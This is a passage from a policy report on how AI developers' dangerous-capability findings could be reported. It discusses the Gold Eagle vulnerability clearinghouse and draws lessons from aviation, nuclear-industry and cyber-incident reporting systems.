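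Gold Eagle is an improvement for the maker of the file-transfer tool. The company with the nine exploits could send all nine flaws to one address, and somebody there would have the job of telling the nine makers. But the company could already write to the makers itself, so Gold Eagle helps most when a flaw affects many products or a maker doesn't answer.

#### Doubts about its size and host

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found that Gold Eagle's value was still unclear. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, said CERT/CC didn't have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She urged the government to record a baseline, because otherwise nobody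 would know whether the programme had helped. As far as the public record shows, the government has not published one.

Sorting reports is still worthwhile. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software have stopped accepting bug reports because AI has produced so many (Otto, 2026, *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*). A coordinator that removed duplicates and false alarms would save those volunteers time. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks false alarms are already less of a problem because companies have become better at using the models. He sees more value in the government telling people which flaws matter and what to do about them.

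The choice of the Treasury also drew criticism. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which partly explains the choice, but Moussouris pointed out that researchers and software makers have working relationships with CERT/CC and CISA, not with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said the government should rebuild CISA instead, and that the private sector was already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have all launched coordination projects, so some of the critics would be competing with Gold Eagle.

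A large store of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for hackers. The Treasury's security record became slightly more worrying in November, when its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took systems offline after intruders gained access to some of them (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). O'Brien and colleagues had named that office as a precedent for a federal clearinghouse. Investigators found no sign that the intruders had reached the office's main financial databases, and Gold Eagle's reports arrive through Carnegie Mellon's platform, so the breach doesn't show that those reports are insecure.

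The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) opposes any government clearinghouse, arguing that state control encourages groupthink and lets officials see companies' private technology. It recommends decentralised disclosure under shared norms, with Project Glasswing as a model. Decentralisation avoids a single store of secrets, but it can leave one company to choose which defenders get help first, as happened with Glasswing.

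#### Flaws, but not capabilities

The order tasks the clearinghouse with finding, checking and fixing "software vulnerabilities" but does not mention reports about what a model can do. If the company submitted its nine flaws, Gold Eagle could handle each one without anyone recording that a single unreleased model had found all nine and could find more. A report that a model can help design a virus would fall outside the clearinghouse's remit.

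Officials might still infer from a sudden rise in one developer's reports that it had a powerful new model, and the Treasury, the NSA and CISA are also responsible for the order's testing process. But section 2(d) doesn't direct the clearinghouse to look for such patterns or pass them on. According to The Record, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes Gold Eagle possible. It is doubtful whether that law protects capability findings.

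The clearinghouse could begin to close this gap by asking on its form whether an AI model found the flaw, which model it was, whether its developer has released it, and how much human help it needed. Answering would take a company little time, but it would reveal something about the company's unreleased models, and some companies would probably leave these questions blank.

### When nobody has to report or act

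Even a voluntary coordinator can notice things that no single finder could. If two developers separately reported the same ability, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings, the office would know that more than one company had it and could shorten its estimate of how long defenders have.

But it can't draw the opposite conclusion from a lack of reports. If no developer reports a model that can design viruses, there may be no such model, or a developer may have one and choose not to report it. By the reasoning in Dye's model, developers will tend to report their milder findings. Officials who forget this could take the lack of reports as reassurance and cut the budget for preparing vaccines.

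A coordinator also can't fix anything by itself. SC Media notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to repair their software. CISA can set deadlines for civilian federal agencies, but those agencies already miss some of them, and coordination doesn't supply the engineers to do the work, as Muncaster (2026) points out in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. A small hospital with no security staff might receive a good warning about the file-transfer tool and still be running the old version when it is attacked.

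The short time available to respond makes this worse. Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw, whereas in March the security company Mandiant found that fixes arrived an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A coordinator that took three weeks to sort its reports would help little with a flaw attackers already knew about.

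Congress could require developers to report without requiring every hospital or software maker to act on each warning, since acting on all of them would be expensive and sometimes a mistake. The agencies that lead the working groups would only have to record what they did with each report and explain to a congressional committee when they did nothing. That wouldn't guarantee a good response, but somebody outside the agency could find out if a warning had sat unread for three months before an attack.

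## What voluntary reporting achieved in other industries

Pilots, nuclear plant operators and victims of cyberattacks have been able to report dangers voluntarily for decades. Two recent studies look to industries like these for lessons about AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines nine American industries, and *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) compares eleven reporting systems. Both studies are mostly about events in which an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. Capability findings come before such events, so some of the lessons don't apply well to them.

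### Aviation's independent recipient

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

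The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and the airline pilots' union told the agency that someone else had to receive the information. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the programme in April 1976 and named it the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The ASRS received about 400 reports a month from the start, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

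The jump from no reports to 400 a month is good evidence that the choice of recipient matters. But an FAA official also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, which makes the recipient's effect hard to isolate. The two changes probably reinforced each other.

NASA protects reporters by removing their names. Its analysts read each report, sometimes phone the sender with questions, return the strip of the form that identifies the sender, and destroy the original. But NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the responsible agencies with the name attached.

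Under this immunity, the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions. SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and California could offer a similar waiver to developers that breach them.

| Condition of the FAA's waiver | What it would mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | No protection for deliberately skipping a test that the framework required |
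| It involved no crime or accident and revealed no lack of competence | No protection once the model had caused an accident |
| The FAA has found no other violation by the same person in the past five years | A company that releases several models a year could lose its protection quickly |
| The person reports to NASA within 10 days | The company couldn't save the finding for launch day |

But a waiver like this would do little for the hypothetical company with the nine exploits, because the company has broken no rule and so faces no fine.

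#### What the reports can and cannot measure

The number of reports grew to about 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and reached 106,087 in 2023. The total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. The FAA had narrowed its original immunity in 1979, so the growth suggests a limited waiver is enough to keep people reporting.

NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. It can't order recipients to act on them, but some do. In 2023, for example, it passed on a warning about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

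It is much harder to say whether all this has prevented accidents, and NASA calls the number prevented "unknowable". It can't be worked out from the number of reports. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, and the obvious explanation is that the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. Anyone can check this because data on the number of flights are public. Gailmard and colleagues argue that you can tell little about the size of a risk from reports without a base rate, meaning some measure of how often the thing could have gone wrong. People also choose whether to report, and a pilot who has broken a rule has an extra reason to do so.

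A body that coordinates reports of dangerous AI capabilities would have the same difficulty. If it received ten reports one year and twenty the next, the models might have become more dangerous or the companies more candid. To tell which, it would need to know how many tests the companies had run, which is another argument for a public record of tests.

Anonymous reporting would not transfer well to AI. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but only a few companies build frontier models. Defenders may also need to know which model has a dangerous capability, whereas a confusing taxiway is the same hazard whoever reports it. Separating the recipient of reports from the regulator is easier to copy. A body that could take a company's model off the market would be in the same position as the FAA when it received no reports.

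#### The railroads' version

NASA also runs a copy of ASRS for American railroads, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System. It offers much the same promises, but Wei and Heim found that only 23 of about 800 railroads had joined. Some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, but railroad workers can use their industry's reporting system only if their employer has joined. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the largest freight railroads promised to take part. By the spring of 2024, only two had started, each with a trial for some of its workers.

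AI looks more like the railroads here, because developers control both the findings and the confidentiality agreements that bind their staff and evaluators. A reporting system that depended on companies joining would probably miss the reluctant ones. A system open to individuals could receive reports from staff and evaluators at those companies too, as long as the law or the company released them from their confidentiality agreements.

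Wei and Heim have other doubts about copying aviation's voluntary reporting. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical data, and general-purpose models can cause harm in many industries at once. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist at AI companies.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The nuclear industry also missed a warning, much as aviation had. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut off the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered little damage. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his managers to send plants new instructions. The managers still had not sent them by March 1979, when a similar sequence of events at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted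 part of a reactor's core.

That December, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A presidential commission had told them to set and police their own safety standards, and every American company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to the institute. It works in two main ways:

- About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant, watches people work, and gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. The team reports its conclusions to the utility's chief executive.
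- Plants send in accounts of equipment failures and mistakes. Analysts pick out those that could happen elsewhere and send recommendations to all the plants. Later visits check whether each plant has acted on them.

A nuclear plant that ignores a recommendation can expect a follow-up visit from a team of its peers, who will ask why. Most arrangements for AI findings don't address what happens when a company fails to act. Gold Eagle, for example, doesn't direct companies to fix their software.

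#### Insurance and the regulator

Utilities have financial reasons to care about their grades. The insurer they jointly own requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk, as well as whether they follow the rules. Federal law also gives each company a financial stake in the others' safety, because after a severe accident at any reactor, the owners of every reactor may have to contribute more than $150 million per reactor.

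Even so, peer pressure sometimes had little effect until the regulator showed that it would act. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes what happened at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's president and chairman soon left.

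The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has never relied on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) alone to learn about problems at plants. It requires plants to report many kinds of events, some within an hour. INPO can therefore concentrate on less serious problems that plants don't have to report to the NRC, and a utility would have to break the law to hide a serious event.

#### Results and a serious failure

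Nuclear plants became more reliable in the years after INPO's creation. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980, and about one or fewer by the mid-1990s. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period and every shutdown cost the utility money.

The system also missed a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had given the early warning in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding in the pressure. The corrosion had developed over several years, and neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it. The owner later agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that its employees had misled the NRC. Inspectors who rely on a company to disclose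 its problems can miss the ones it leaves out, and so could AI evaluators.

INPO keeps its grades confidential, so people who live near a plant can't find out how it scored. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a public-interest group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally publish them. The secrecy makes utilities more candid with each other, but the public has to trust that the industry uses the reports well.

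#### Could AI developers copy it?

As with INPO, member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum and share warnings through it. But the Forum has not announced any inspections of its members, and a member can withhold a finding without anyone coming to inspect its tests.

Adding inspections would be harder for AI companies than it was for utilities. In 1979, most utilities had a local monopoly, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning a competitor's secrets. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's unreleased models would learn a great deal that OpenAI could use. Independent evaluators such as METR could do the inspections instead, as long as they had the right to return after a harsh report.

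The timing of visits would also have to change. A visit every two years suits a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI company could train and release several models in that time. INPO's analysts can compare a new report with a long history of failures at similar plants. AI has no comparable history, so reviewers would often have to guess which weak signals matter.

AI companies have some sense of a shared fate, because a disaster involving one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But such a disaster could also send that company's customers to its rivals, and the companies have no common insurance fund that would make them pay for each other's disasters.

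The largest difference between nuclear power and AI is the regulator. A nuclear plant can't operate without an NRC licence, so the NRC can close it. No American agency licenses frontier models, and the government had to use export controls to withdraw Anthropic's models in June 2026. Self-policing by the AI industry would start without the threat of closure that made INPO's criticism effective at Peach Bottom.

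### Cyberattack victims who tell nobody

It is usually impossible to count the victims who don't report a crime, but the FBI came close with Hive, a criminal group that locked organisations' files and demanded a ransom. In July 2022, agents secretly gained access to Hive's network and could see whom it was attacking. When the FBI announced the operation the following January, its director said that only about 20% of the victims had contacted law enforcement.

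Hive's victims had better reasons to report than most finders of AI capabilities would have. They knew they had been attacked, they needed help, and the FBI had keys that could unlock their files, although the victims could not have known that. The company with the nine exploits has lost nothing and doesn't need help. The one-in-five figure is a strong reason to doubt that companies will report simply because reporting would be useful, though it can't be applied directly to AI developers, which are fewer and better known to officials.

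#### Sharing centres

American companies also share warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, usually one for each industry. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to create them. The financial industry's centre opened the next year and has one of the best reputations. Criminals often try the same attack on many banks, so a bank that shares a warning will probably soon need one from another bank.

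Other sharing arrangements have done worse. In 2016, the Department of Homeland Security opened an automated system through which companies and agencies could exchange technical signs of a cyberattack, such as the addresses of computers used in it. By mid-2018, around 190 organisations outside the federal government had signed up, but only six were contributing. The department's inspector general later found that participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of signs shared had dropped by 93%. One cause was that a major federal contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns.

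This is a free-rider problem, since members can receive other members' warnings without sending any. The Frontier Model Forum's members could do the same without outsiders noticing. Kolt and colleagues' proposal to give reports only to developers that contribute would help, but it would exclude hospitals and other defenders that have nothing to contribute.

Some centres have had trouble with money or trust. The centre for state and local governments began charging for membership after its federal funding ended in September 2025, which is hard on small towns with no security staff. The electricity industry's centre belongs to the organisation that enforces the industry's reliability rules. The organisation has had to separate the centre's staff from its enforcement staff so that utilities don't fear being fined for sharing a warning.

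In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a similar centre for AI. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the centre would share information about AI security threats to critical infrastructure. That might include a warning about the nine exploits, but might not include a finding about biological weapons.

### The slow move to compulsory cyber reports

Congress decided in 2022 that voluntary reporting was not enough. It passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) after major attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, as SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) explains. Covered organisations will have to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and report a ransom payment within 24 hours.

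Those duties have not yet begun because CISA has not issued the final rule defining who is covered and which incidents count. The version it proposed in April 2024 would apply to an estimated 316,000 organisations, and many commenters asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) warned that the final version could still change materially.

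A law on capability findings might take less time to put into effect, since it would apply to perhaps ten companies. But CISA has spent years arguing over the definition of an incident, and a capability finding is harder to define because it doesn't leave evidence like a damaged computer or a stolen file. Developers would have released many new models by the time an agency settled the wording. Congress could save time by listing the subjects of reportable tests in the law itself, as Executive Order 14110 did.

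A capability law could usefully borrow CIRCIA's incentive to report. Regulators generally can't use a report as the basis for penalising the company that filed it. If a company fails to report, CISA can subpoena the information, and regulators and prosecutors can use what it obtains. A company is therefore safer reporting than waiting for CISA to find out. The voluntary safe harbours for AI findings protect those who report, but they add no risk for those who stay silent.

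#### Whether compulsory reports work

Some evidence suggests that legal duties change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by the legal scholar Aniket Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Companies may have protected their data better to avoid having to report breaches.

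The same study shows how companies exploit gaps in the wording. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, which a thief can't read without the key. Companies then failed to report breaches even when the thief had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Google DeepMind's promise to notify governments exempts dangers the company considers mitigated, and an AI law with a similar exemption would encourage the same behaviour.

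Reporting duties can also make companies more secretive. Firms that expect lawsuits may deliberately write less down, as Wei and Heim point out, and that would leave less for an auditor or a court to find. Many separate duties can overlap. By 2023, there were at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents across 22 federal agencies, and some duplicated each other. AI developers already face reporting rules with different recipients and deadlines in California, New York, Illinois and Europe.

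### Combining a duty with a voluntary channel

Both comparative studies favour combining compulsory and voluntary reporting. Gailmard and colleagues would require AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events, and let users and others report less serious ones voluntarily. The US Food and Drug Administration already combines the two. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that about 90% of the reports in its central database come from device manufacturers that are legally required to send them.

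Wei and Heim add that one system rarely succeeds at both punishing companies and learning from them, because the threat of a fine deters frank reports. Aviation avoids this by using several systems. Airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, and their pilots can report smaller mistakes to NASA. For AI, a regulator could receive the results of a few named tests, and a separate body with no power to punish could collect early signs of dangerous capabilities and doubtful results.

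The second channel might receive more useful information than the first. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a system limited to serious harm would have missed most of them. Most capability findings also fit Wei and Heim's argument that some AI hazards may be discoverable only by experts or red-teamers, who may need a different channel from ordinary users.

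According to Gailmard and colleagues, a company has less discretion when its report starts from an actual event than when it assesses its own risks. Accident reporting in aviation limits discretion in this way, because an airline can't choose whether its aircraft has crossed the wrong runway. The same limit wouldn't apply to AI capability findings, which a developer can avoid by not testing properly. A capability law modelled on accident reporting would therefore also have to set rules for the tests.
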